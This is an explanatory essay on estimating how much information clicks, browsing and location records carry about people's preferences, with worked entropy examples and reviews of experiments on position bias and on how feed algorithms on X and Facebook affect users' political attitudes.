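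A better-informed observer also knows how often she visits each site. Half of her visits are to mail, a quarter to news, and an eighth each to video and the shop. The standard entropy formula gives 1.75 bits per visit.

The last measure, the entropy rate, accounts for every pattern in the order of her visits. She always goes back to mail after visiting another site, so half of her visits are completely predictable and hold no information. Suppose that after mail she chooses news half the time, video a quarter of the time and the shop a quarter of the time, with no other pattern. Each of those choices holds 1.5 bits, so the entropy rate, which is the average over all visits, is 0.75 bits per visit.

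| What the observer knows | Bits per visit | Bits in 16 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 2 | 32 |
| Frequency of visits as well | 1.75 | 28 |
| Order of visits as well | 0.75 | 12 |

With real data, researchers do not know the rule behind someone's visits, so they usually estimate the entropy rate with a method borrowed from file compression. At each position in the sequence, they find the shortest run of visits starting there that has not appeared before. Long runs mean that the person is repeating herself. If the sequence has $n$ entries and these runs have an average length of $\bar\Lambda$, the estimate is

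$$S\approx\frac{\log_2 n}{\bar\Lambda}$$

For the invented log, the average run is 3.06 visits long, so the estimate is $4/3.06\approx1.3$ bits. The true figure is 0.75 bits. The estimate is too high because 16 visits are too few to show her habits clearly. Kulshrestha and colleagues found that results became stable at about 100 entries, and they excluded 693 users with shorter sequences, leaving 1,455.

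They then converted entropy into predictability, the highest share of entries that any method could predict correctly from the earlier ones. A result in information theory called Fano's inequality gives an upper limit $\Pi$ through the equation

$$S=h(\Pi)+(1-\Pi)\log_2(N-1)$$

where $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable. With 0.75 bits and four sites, $\Pi$ is about 87 per cent. In this case one can also work out the best possible score directly. The observer is always right when the woman goes back to mail, and right half the time when she leaves it, which makes 75 per cent. Estimates from this equation can therefore be well above what anyone could achieve.

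### What browsing and location data contain

Kulshrestha and colleagues found that the sites visited by the web users they studied were, on average, at most 85 per cent predictable from one minute of activity to the next. The figure was below 5 per cent for an observer who knew only how many sites a person used.

Much of that predictability comes from users staying on the same site. The limit fell to 69 per cent for predicting which different site a user would visit next, or 59 per cent without the shortest visits. Users who stayed longer on each site were also more predictable, with a correlation of 0.65.

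The average user visited about 150 sites in the month. For such a user, 85 per cent predictability corresponds to roughly 1.7 bits per minute, so an hour of active browsing contains about 100 bits of information about which sites she used. Each move to a different site contains about 3.1 bits at 69 per cent predictability, compared with 7.2 bits if she chose among her 150 sites at random. By comparison, a single 80-character web address takes 640 bits to store.

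The estimates cover sites, not individual pages or what people did on them. Predictability was lower when the researchers distinguished pages and higher when they grouped sites into categories. The data also come from desktop computers in one country in October 2018, and few of the users were over 65. People may browse differently on their phones, which they can use in spare moments away from home or work.

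People's movements are even more predictable. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 45,000 mobile phone users by Song and colleagues (2010). Song and colleagues recorded each user's hourly location as the phone mast that handled a call, and put the limit of predictability at about 93 per cent. The limit was much the same for people who regularly travelled long distances. If someone uses 50 masts, 93 per cent predictability corresponds to about 0.76 bits an hour, or 18 bits a day, which is less than the storage needed for three letters of text.

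Phone mast data is too coarse to separate an office from the café next door, and it included a person's location only when they used their phone for calls. For most users, the location was unknown for less than 80 per cent of hours, so the gaps could still be large.

The resolution of the data also affects the result. In a later study that Xu and colleagues cite, the limit rose from about 90 to 93 per cent when researchers used larger map squares, which merge nearby places. Recording locations less often lowered it. A predictability figure therefore means little without the size of the places and the time between readings.

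Smith and colleagues pointed out that the original calculation assumes people can go directly from any place to any other. They counted only the places someone could reach in one step, which lowered the limit by more than 30 per cent in some settings. In the invented log, the same correction lowers the limit from 87 per cent to 85, because the woman never goes directly from one site to more than three others. Even so, Song and colleagues' figure is plausible for coarse data. Other researchers used phone records from 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire and correctly predicted over 90 per cent of locations with a simple model based only on each person's current location.

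Predictable behaviour can still express a strong preference. A man who opens the same newspaper every morning adds almost no new information each time, but he might be very upset if it closed. Someone who keeps switching between channels produces more information and may not care for any of them. Low entropy means an observer can learn a person's habits quickly, and further records of the same kind add little.

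### The estimate of 10 bits per second

Records of site visits and phone-mast connections capture only a small part of what people do. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that all of a person's behaviour carries about 10 bits per second, which sets an upper limit on how much such records could capture.

Their main example is a typist copying a handwritten manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters per word, she presses ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so her output is

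$$2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{s}}\times5\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}}\times1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}}=10\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}$$

She could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, and choosing among 1,000 equally likely options takes about 10 bits.

The calculation leaves out how hard she presses the keys and whether she yawns, because neither affects the text. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes this as counting only the differences that change the outcome of a task. A log of her keystrokes could contain far more data, such as the duration of every press, without raising the estimate.

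Zheng and Meister converted results from earlier studies and competition records into bits, without running new experiments. For example, a Rubik's cube has about $2^{65}$ arrangements, and a champion who solves it blindfolded studies it for 5.5 seconds, so he takes in about 12 bits per second.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
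| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The table supports "tens of bits at most" better than it supports exactly 10. The estimates vary partly because researchers count different things. According to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025), speech carries about 39 bits per second if researchers analyse its sounds but about 13 if they analyse its words.

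Many of these people were also working as fast as they could, which feed users seldom do. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports that people who only move a mouse to targets and click transmit about 5 or 6 bits per second. At 10 bits per second, a VK user could express 210 bits in the 21 seconds she spends on an average clip, but the log has room for only 14 bits about what she did.

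The main published criticism comes from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue in a comment on the paper that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement (Xie and Alanwar, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, 2026). They say that controlling movement occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei had earlier called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but suggested that including activities such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information*, 2025).

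Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing using the example of kittens that grow up seeing only roughly vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapt, but learning that lines fall within 40 degrees instead of 180 amounts to only $\log_2(180/40)\approx2$ bits. This suggests that the brain may absorb little from a flood of images, but it does not answer an objection about controlling muscles. In Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, Meister accepts that faster unconscious processing is possible in principle but says he has seen no evidence for it. The behavioural economist Colin Camerer suggests there that experiments may not show everything the brain can do, and recommends studying experts at much more complicated tasks.

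The deliberate rate is more relevant for estimating human input to a platform, because movements such as those that keep a person balanced do not usually express a choice.

### A day of motion data

Suppose a woman carries a motion sensor that measures acceleration along three axes 100 times a second and stores each reading in 16 bits. It produces

$$3\times100\times16=4{,}800\ \text{bits per second}$$

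or about 415 million bits a day. If she takes it off and leaves it on a table for eight hours while she sleeps, it still produces 138 million of them.

If she is awake for 16 hours and her behaviour carries 10 bits per second throughout, her total for the day is

$$16\times3{,}600\times10=576{,}000\ \text{bits}$$

The sensor therefore stores 720 times as much data as she could supply through deliberate behaviour. Even at 50 bits per second, the highest rate in Zheng and Meister's table, she would supply 2.9 million bits, or 0.7 per cent of the file.

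The sensor also does not record most of those 576,000 bits, which include everything she says, types and decides. A ten-minute walk to a shop takes up 2.9 million bits of storage, but her decisions to set out, take a certain route and perhaps turn back for an umbrella amount to only a handful of bits. The rest describes her gait, the pavement and the sensor's electronic noise.

To isolate her contribution, the researcher needs a rule for what counts as a decision, such as when she leaves a building or which way she turns, and should estimate the entropy of the sequence of those decisions. Compressing the file would not isolate it, because compression removes repetition and random noise has none, so much of the noise would remain.

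Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection matters more here than for clicks, because a motion sensor records the kind of movement they describe. If unconscious control counts as human input, the person's share of the file could be much larger. The extra bits might help a doctor notice an injured knee, but they would not be instructions to anyone. Jiang makes a similar distinction for devices that read brain activity, where a signal that a computer can decode becomes something the person expresses only when she selects and confirms it.

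Even the 576,000 bits measure her behaviour, not her preferences. Zheng and Meister's typist produces 10 bits a second, but she is copying somebody else's manuscript, and her keystrokes would be the same whether or not she agreed with it. Likewise, the motion sensor might show that its wearer caught the 7.40 every weekday in November, but not whether she would have taken a later bus if there had been one.

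## Separating the user's choice from what the platform showed

A user can click only on what the platform shows her. Her exposure is what the platform shows, in which order and with which default settings. Her clicks depend partly on this exposure and partly on her, so an analyst who wants to learn about her has to separate the two.

Call what she wants $X$, her click $Y$ and her exposure $E$. The conditional mutual information

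$$I(X;Y\mid E)=H(Y\mid E)-H(Y\mid X,E)$$

is the number of bits that the click gives about her wishes to an observer who already knows what was on the screen. The first term is that observer's uncertainty about the click. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the observer also knew what she wanted, because people are sometimes careless or in a hurry.

### A list of two articles

Suppose a news app shows a woman two articles, A and B, on each visit, and she opens one. She would prefer A on half of her visits and B on the other half. On 80 visits in 100, she is in a hurry and opens whichever article is on top. On the other 20, she reads both headlines and opens the one she prefers.

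If the app tosses a coin to choose the order, her clicks match her preferences on 60 visits in 100. An observer who ignores the order gets 0.03 bits from each click, as in the earlier example with 60 matches. An observer who knows the order gets 0.11 bits. When A is on top, she opens it 90 per cent of the time, which leaves $h(0.9)\approx0.47$ bits of uncertainty about her click. If the observer also knew her preference, the uncertainty would be zero when she prefers A and $h(0.8)\approx0.72$ bits when she prefers B, or 0.36 on average. The difference between 0.47 and 0.36 is the information in her click about her preference. Most of it comes from the 10 visits in 100 on which she opens the lower article, which she does only when she prefers it.

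An observer who knows nothing yet has one bit of uncertainty about the user's click. The order of the articles accounts for 0.53 bits, her preference for 0.11, and whether she was in a hurry for the remaining 0.36.

Now suppose her habits stay the same, but the app has learned her tastes and puts the article she prefers at the top on 90 of every 100 visits.

| How the app orders the articles | Clicks that match her preference | Bits per click, ignoring the order | Bits per click, knowing the order |
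|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60 in 100 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Her favourite on top 90 times in 100 | 92 in 100 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Her favourite always on top | 100 in 100 | 1 | 0 |

The second row has 92 matches, only two more than the 90 someone would get by always opening the top article without reading anything. In the last row, her clicks match her preferences perfectly but add no information beyond the order of the articles.

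She can still have influence when the last column is zero. The app must have learned her tastes, probably from her earlier clicks, and her influence should be attributed to those clicks. The conditional figure counts only what a new click adds, so an analyst who sums it over many visits avoids counting the same preference again each time the app acts on it.

### What happens when researchers change the order

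Real lists can be nearly as lopsided as this one. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eye movements of Cornell students as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first much more. Google might simply have put the better result first, so in a second round the researchers swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the whole list for others, without any student suspecting a change.

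Separate judges assessed how promising each result looked. The normal and swapped groups together had 60 pages on which the judges preferred one of the top two results and the student clicked on exactly one of those two.

| Result the judges preferred | Clicks on the first result | Clicks on the second result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 34 | 2 |
| Second | 15 | 9 |

Even when the second result was better, the students chose the first result 15 out of 24 times. By the calculation used for the two articles, each of these clicks gives about 0.12 bits of information on which result the judges preferred. This estimate is rough because it is based on 60 clicks by a small group of students, and the judges' preferences may have differed slightly from the students'.

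The students did respond to quality. When the list was in reverse order, the average position of the results they clicked on went from 2.7 to 4.0, and they clicked less often.

Joachims and colleagues recommend treating clicks as comparisons. If a student passes over the first two results and clicks on the third, she has probably looked at all three and prefers the third. In the first round, these comparisons agreed with the judges 81 per cent of the time, not far below the judges' 90 per cent agreement with each other. Another rule, that a clicked result is better than the one just below it, scored 84 per cent. However, someone who always clicked on the first result would have scored 62 per cent by that rule, because Google's order is fairly good. Under the first rule, her clicks would produce no comparisons, because she never passes over a result.

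People searching for their own purposes may be more careful than students answering set questions. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) persuaded 85 people to install a browser extension that rearranged their everyday search results. For each search, the extension picked an arrangement at random and applied it in about 40 milliseconds, too fast for users to notice. The study collected more than 45,000 usable clicks over five months, almost all on Google.

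Google's top-ranked result got 43 per cent of clicks when shown first, 24 per cent when shown second and about 16 per cent when shown third. Whichever result was shown first got the most clicks, but Google's top-ranked result got more clicks there than its second- or third-ranked result did. People were therefore responding to both relevance and position, so their clicks did not reflect stable preferences alone.

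The participants were people the researchers knew or could contact, not a representative sample. But the European Commission had reported a similar effect in the UK for a result that fell two places, so the finding is probably not unique to this group.

### Performative power

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues were measuring what Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, had defined two years earlier. Performative power is the degree to which a platform can change its users' behaviour by changing its algorithm. Number the users from 1 to $N$. Let $b_k$ be what user $k$ does now, $b_k^{a}$ what she would do if the platform took some other action $a$, and $d$ the distance between the two. Then

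$$P=\max_{a}\;\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb E\big[d(b_k,\,b_k^{a})\big]$$

Performative power is the largest average distance that the platform could move users' behaviour with a single action. The $\mathbb E$ allows for chance in what people do. The investigator chooses which actions to consider, which behaviour to record and how to measure distance, so a platform has many performative powers.

Swapping Google's top two results changes the share of people who click on the result originally ranked first by 19 percentage points, so Google's performative power over that behaviour is at least 0.19. Moving that result down two places raises the lower bound to 0.27. The true value could be higher, partly because Google could make more drastic changes and partly because an average can hide changes that cancel out. If a new layout made half of users click on a result more often and the other half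 less often, total clicks might stay the same even though everyone's behaviour had changed.

The effects of rank and design can add up. On pages that normally carry a box of shopping offers, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate that adding the box and advertisements while moving the first result down one place costs that result 66 per cent of its clicks. Such pages made up only about 3 per cent of the data, but they matter commercially. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service over rivals. As an illustration, the researchers imagine a rival that gets 80 per cent of its visitors from Google, 70 per cent of them while it is among the top two results. If a change of layout removes about 53 per cent of those clicks, Google can redirect

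$$0.8\times0.7\times0.53\approx0.30$$

or 30 per cent of the rival's traffic, without any change in what shoppers want.

Hardt and colleagues distinguish learning from steering using performative power, a platform's ability to change how people behave. A platform with little power can only predict what people will do and adapt. A platform with a lot of power can also make people more predictable, for example by recommending videos they find hard to resist. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a platform understands its users' wishes. In Hardt and colleagues' theoretical model, personalisation increases a firm's power and competition reduces it, and two firms offering perfect substitutes may have none. Few feeds have a perfect substitute, because users who switch can't bring their friends and followed accounts with them.

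### Correcting clicks for exposure

A platform can measure how rank affects clicks on its own pages by shuffling the order of articles on a small share of visits. Each article then appears equally often in every position, so any systematic difference in clicks between positions must be due to position itself.

The analyst can use these differences to correct ordinary logs through inverse propensity weighting. The propensity here is the probability $e_i$ that a user looks at the place where the article appeared on occasion $i$. Let $c_i$ be 1 if she clicked and 0 if she did not. After $n$ occasions, the estimated share of users who would click on the article if they looked at it is

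$$\hat r=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{e_i}$$

Suppose 90 per cent of users look at the top of a page and 30 per cent look at the fourth place. Among 1,000 users, the top article gets 180 clicks and the fourth gets 90. Dividing the clicks by these propensities gives 200 and 300, the clicks that would be expected if every user looked at both places. The lower article gets half the clicks but appeals to more of the people who see it. Shuffling the articles reveals only the ratio of the two propensities, here three to one, but that is enough to rank the articles.

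The method works badly for parts of the page where people seldom look. If only 1 per cent of users look at the bottom, an article there that appeals to 20 per cent of them will get about two clicks from 1,000 users, and each click counts as 100. The typical error in the estimate of its appeal is about 14 percentage points, compared with 1.4 at the top. The method cannot estimate the appeal of an article that the platform never shows, because there are no clicks to weight.

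Weighting also assumes that once a user has looked at a result, its position doesn't affect whether they click it. The students studied by Joachims and colleagues looked at the first two results about equally often but still clicked the first more often, apparently because they trusted Google's ranking. Dividing clicks by how often people look at each position would leave the effect of that trust in the estimate. Using propensities estimated from clicks on shuffled lists would remove some of the effect, but only if trust raises clicks on good and bad results by the same proportion.

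Shuffling gives some users worse results, and they may react to that. A Bing experiment in the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week for this reason. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had to assume that rearranging the results of one search would not change what people did in the next. That assumption is reasonable for two swapped links, but less so for a political feed that someone reads every day for weeks.

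### When exposure changes what people want

Reading can change people's minds, so what a platform shows users can affect what they later prefer. The discussion so far has left this out by assuming that each user has a fixed preference, which the layout only helps or hinders.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, report an experiment on 4,965 active US users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. Users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. The algorithmic feed was the default, and 76 per cent of participants were using it when the study began. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

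| Outcome | Effect of turning the algorithm on | Effect of turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Giving priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considering the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Not having a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Following at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

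Only the effects in the middle column are statistically significant. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each side. The estimates for turning the algorithm on are imprecise because they depend on about 1,200 people. For the question on Trump, the plausible range is 0.8 to 10.2 points. Co-author Philine Widmer told PsyPost that the researchers had not expected such a one-sided result (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026).

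The researchers' explanation is that people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained slightly more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and fewer from news organisations (11 per cent instead of 27). Users who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in those of people who had never switched, so turning the algorithm off would not have removed those posts.

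Even a chronological feed may not be a clean record of a user's choices. It contains only accounts she decided to follow, but the platform's algorithm may have introduced her to many of them.

Another possible explanation is that users who had chosen the chronological feed may have responded differently to the same posts, since they were slightly older and better educated than other users and used X more for news. Adjusting for such characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. The effect also seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

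The experiment also does not prove that X set out to promote conservative views. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds of the same Twitter users at the same time in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts were more visible in the algorithmic feeds, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how agitating the accounts' posts were, whether they were verified and whether Elon Musk, the platform's owner, had replied to or shared them. The comparison involved no random assignment, so it cannot establish why the algorithm ranked posts as it did. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the change in attitudes may be a by-product of ranking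 for engagement, which could favour other views elsewhere.

### Why the Facebook and Instagram experiments found no change

Earlier experiments had suggested that feeds have little effect on political attitudes. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

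Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. For the treatment group, they kept the algorithm on but changed it to demote all content from friends, pages and groups that appeared to share the user's politics. Such content fell to 36 per cent of what these users saw, compared with 54 per cent in the control group. After up to three months, the researchers found no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes.

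These results conflict less with the X experiment than they seem to. Guess and colleagues turned an algorithm off for people who were used to it, and in the X experiment, turning the algorithm off also had no detectable effect on attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues also altered the feeds of existing users, who kept their friends and the pages they followed. Neither team turned an algorithm on for people who had been avoiding it.

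The teams also measured different things. The Meta studies concentrated on lasting attitudes such as hostility towards the other party, which did not change on X either. The opinions that changed on X were about current events, on which people may be less settled. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on their eight measures. The overall shift in policy and news attitudes on X was 0.12, so they could have missed a slightly smaller effect on Facebook. X in 2023 also had a different owner from Facebook in 2020 and carried more political content.

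Gauthier and colleagues find some support for their explanation in a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. Deactivation removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm, but it also removes everything else people do on the platform, so the result is only suggestive.

None of these experiments measures how ranking affects what people post. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, raise this problem with Guess and colleagues' study. If angry posts attract more readers, people may write more of them, and these will reach users on both feeds. Comparing the two groups then misses any effect common to both.

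### What to subtract

The effects of rank and layout are the easier ones to separate from the user's choice. The analyst needs a record of everything the platform showed, including defaults, and where it appeared, because a log of clicks alone omits what the user was shown but did not click. With that record, the analyst can compare clicks with survey answers separately for each arrangement, and report how closely the clicks of someone who always chose the top item would have matched those answers. If the platform never varied an arrangement, the analyst should report that the effect of the layout is unknown, because treating all those clicks as preferences would count the platform's decisions as the user's.

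Comparing a user's clicks with what she endorses does not show whether the feed changed her preferences. Suppose a woman endorses 30 of every 100 gossip posts she sees, and after a year of a feed full of gossip she endorses 50. If her clicks match her endorsements perfectly both times, the preference content of each click rises from 0.88 bits to 1 bit. By this measure she has become more expressive, although the feed caused the change. Asking her more carefully would not reveal the feed's influence, because her answers are sincere both times.

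To detect a change in people's views, researchers have to survey them before the exposure and keep a random group away from it. They can then subtract the average effect, but they cannot identify whose views changed. In the X experiment, 41 per cent of the users who switched to the algorithmic feed lacked a positive view of Zelensky, compared with 33 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological one. At least 7 in every 100 users would probably have answered differently on the other feed.

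It is also debatable whether all 7 opinions should be attributed to the platform. Some of these users may have read a good argument that they would still accept on reflection, as they might have in a newspaper. The chronological feed also favours accounts that post often, so it is not a neutral baseline. Every feed needs some order, so an estimate of a platform's influence is always relative to another feed, and the analyst should say which one.

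## Comparing engagement with what users say they value

An analyst who knows what a platform showed someone can then compare her reactions with what she says she values. Researchers have made this comparison for tweets, for personal values such as caring and tradition, for news articles and for time spent on apps. They usually report averages and correlations, which sometimes allow a rough estimate in bits.

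### Ratings of tweets from two feeds

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each user installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed while hiding them. Twitter chose these tweets by predicting reactions such as retweeting, replying or lingering for at least two minutes. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, shuffled the two sets together, and asked about each tweet whether the user wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

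Many people took part more than once, so Milli and colleagues had 1,730 sets of answers.

| Answer | Chronological feed | Engagement-ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: yes | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All tweets: no | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political tweets: yes | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Political tweets: no | 16.2% | 22.0% |

The remaining answers were "indifferent". If a yes counts as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1, the ranked tweets scored 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but the ranked political tweets scored 0.18 lower. (The standard deviation measures how much average ratings varied between participants.) Both differences are statistically significant, though the overall one is only about 0.02 points on a scale from −1 to 1.

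Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the service with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues also found that turning the algorithm on increased engagement. The algorithm was therefore good at holding people's attention, but it was hardly better than the chronological feed at showing them tweets they said they wanted.

The percentages in the table allow a rough estimate in bits. Suppose an observer draws a tweet at random from equal numbers of ranked and chronological ones. Learning which feed it came from removes about 0.0005 bits of uncertainty about the participant's answer, or 0.004 bits if the tweet is political. By comparison, each decision to click or not gave 0.03 bits in the earlier example with 60 matches in 100. Participants were also less likely to want a political tweet if the algorithm chose it.

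These figures measure how much the algorithm's selection adds to a user's own choice of accounts, which is a demanding test. The two feeds also shared an average of 2.35 tweets out of ten, which makes them look more alike. The figures do not measure how well clicks reflect users' preferences, because the study did not record how participants would have reacted to the tweets while scrolling.

Participants judged that 62 per cent of the political tweets in the ranked feed expressed anger and 44 per cent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52 and 37 per cent in the chronological feed. They also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

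Predicted engagement may not fully explain which tweets the algorithm selected. Tweets by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds, roughly 8 per cent of the total, but only 151 times in the chronological ones. The news site Platformer had alleged that Twitter was artificially boosting his tweets, which Musk denied. If Platformer was right, participants were partly rating the owner's decisions rather than what Twitter had learned from users' behaviour.

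The sample was also younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall. About 77 per cent of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, so the results may be weak evidence of how Republicans rated their feeds.

### What happens when stated preferences choose the tweets

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted to see. From the 20 or so tweets each person had rated, the researchers took the ten that person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement-ranked feed, and they left readers happier.

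However, the feed became less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side barely changed. People apparently wanted less political abuse mainly when it targeted them or their allies.

By contrast, the engagement-ranked feed exposed some people to more opposing views. Among left-leaning participants, right-leaning tweets made up 16 per cent of the political tweets in the ranked feed and 8 per cent in the chronological one. For right-leaning participants, the share of left-leaning tweets was 21 per cent in both. Left-leaning users may have seen more right-leaning tweets because those tweets provoke reactions, and many of these users would have removed them if asked.

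This complicates the idea that asking users what they want corrects for the prejudices that show up in their engagement. An earlier study of Facebook found that ranking by engagement favoured posts from people of the user's own race or religion, and that ranking by stated preference reduced this effect. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side more deliberately than they favour their own race or religion. If so, a feed could give users what they say they want and still make public debate more one-sided.

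Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets may avoid the problem. When the researchers simulated this, the feed contained much less hostility and no larger a share of tweets from the reader's own side. They had not planned any of these simulations in advance, and each drew on only about 20 tweets, half of them already chosen for engagement. A platform could search a far larger pool for civil posts from the other side, which users might be glad to see.

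### Personal values and what X amplifies

Asking users about every tweet is laborious. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) instead asked 715 American users of X about their values, using a standard psychological scheme of 19 values that includes caring, tradition and societal security. The study recruited participants to match the national population on ethnicity, gender and party.

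In September and October 2024, a browser extension collected each user's algorithmic "For You" feed and the posts from accounts she followed. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers then estimated how much expressing a given value raised or lowered the chance that the algorithm would promote a post from a followed account. Finally, they compared the order of these effects with each user's own ordering of the values, using Spearman's rank correlation:

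$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of values and $d$ is the difference between a value's positions in the two orders. The result is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

This table uses four of the 19 values and two invented users to show how the calculation works. X's algorithm most favoured posts expressing societal security, followed by tradition, preservation of nature and caring, in that order.

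| Value | Position in X's amplification | User who puts caring first | User who puts tradition first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal security | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Tradition | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Preservation of nature | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Caring | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The squared differences add up to 18 for the user who puts caring first, so her correlation is −0.8. For the user who puts tradition first, they add up to 4, which gives a correlation of 0.6. An algorithm that treats both users the same way can therefore suit one user's values and conflict with the other's.

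The average correlation across the real participants was −0.150, with a plausible range of −0.169 to −0.132. The posts available from followed accounts matched users' values much better, with a correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. People had chosen accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to pick posts from those accounts that fitted their values less well.

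| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Same measure in the replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Epstein and colleagues' replication, planned in advance, confirmed the mismatch for Democrats and the gap between the parties. For Republicans the correlation changed sign, so the safest reading is that the algorithm's overall tilt was close to neutral for them. A negative average across all users depends on the Democrats in the sample, who pull it down.

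Participants were partly aware of this. Democrats thought the algorithm matched their values less well than Republicans thought it matched theirs, but both groups overestimated the match.

A questionnaire about values is also a less exact benchmark than a rating of a particular post. A nurse who values caring above everything else may use X to follow football, and she would not necessarily be happier with a feed full of posts about compassion. Even a perfectly satisfied user could therefore have a low or negative correlation between stated values and feed content. Comparing the correlation for followed accounts with the one for amplified posts is more informative than either figure alone, because both use the same questionnaire answers.

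### Why replies may have misled the algorithm

Likes and reposts correlated positively with people's values in both parties, while replies were nearly uncorrelated with them. People often reply to a post to argue with it. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says the study found that users engage more with content they disagree with, but the correlations support this only for Democrats' replies, if at all.

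Replies were only 6.8 per cent of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded. Their influence could still have been large, because code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. As an illustration, suppose that the other 93.2 per cent of actions were all likes and that the algorithm simply counted each reply 27 times. Replies would then supply

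$$\frac{6.8\times27}{6.8\times27+93.2}\approx0.66$$

or about two-thirds of the total score. The real system weights predictions, not past actions, and it weights reposts differently from likes, so this is only a sketch of how a rare reaction can dominate a feed.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that the result is a feedback loop in which a Democrat argues with a post that offends her, the algorithm predicts that she will reply to similar posts, and it shows her more of them. They have not tested this causally. Their engagement data consist of 961 actions by 149 people, which would include only about 65 replies.

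Other people's behaviour may contribute too. Posts with many likes, reposts and replies across the platform tended to express values closer to those of Republicans. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein says that X might carry more right-wing content, or that Democrats might be more inclined to respond to posts they dislike.

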